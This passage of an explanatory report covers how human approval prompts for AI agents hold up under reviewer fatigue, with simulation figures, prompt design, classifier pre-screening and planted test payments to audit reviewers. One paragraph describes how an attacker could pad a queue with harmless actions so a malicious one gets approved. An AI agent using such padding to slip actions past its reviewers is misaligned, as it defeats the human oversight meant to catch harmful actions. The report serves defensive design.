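where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while asking about all of them let through 57%. Turan's best policy asks about far more actions than 50 in 200, partly because the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and the model that scored the actions was poor at separating dangerous ones from safe ones. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people.

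The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If the gate requires approval for 88% of routine actions, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions before a malicious one gets it approved 40% of the time. If the gate requires approval for only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

Yan's results are evidence against relying on the number of prompts alone. People who received 10 prompts approved slightly more of the overreach than people who received 18 (46% compared with 40%). Either a difference of eight prompts is too small to matter, or the content of a prompt matters more than how many came before it.

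### Which actions to send to a person

Even the best gate in the table lets more than eight of the ten harmful actions through. Improving the prompts could therefore help more than adjusting how many are sent. If people refused unsafe requests as often as they did with Hossain and colleagues' consequence prompt, they would stop about six of the eight harmful actions in a set of 50 prompts. This estimate is optimistic, because half of the requests in that study were unsafe and people expect unsafe requests less when they are rare. At 33 seconds each, 50 decisions would also take about 28 minutes, and 200 would take nearly two hours.

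These figures suggest sending a person well under 50 requests per session, and preferably only a handful. Software can handle the clearest cases. For example, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside site, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft also favours referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Of these, the actions most worth a person's time depend on something only that person knows or can find out, such as whose files the agent may delete or whether a supplier really has changed banks.

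Some of these questions can come before the agent starts. If a user says during planning that the agent may delete only the user's own files, that one answer settles dozens of later deletions. For long tasks, a few checks along the way can also help. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) placed checks where a mathematical model predicted they would save the most time, weighing time lost to interruptions against time lost to redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. The study dealt with ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

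A harness could also reduce prompts by learning from past approvals, but this is risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue and doesn't show that the user wants the same action approved automatically next time. If a user clicked "allow" on 50 payments without reading them, the harness would learn to allow later payments without asking.

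A company can test its own reviewers instead of relying on Anthropic's two percentages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers still catch them. The company in the invoice example could occasionally insert a test payment to an unverified account and set the harness to cancel it whatever the reviewer decides. If the staff usually approve these payments, the company shouldn't count on the approval prompt to stop a real one, and should make the payment tool require a verified `Payee` object.
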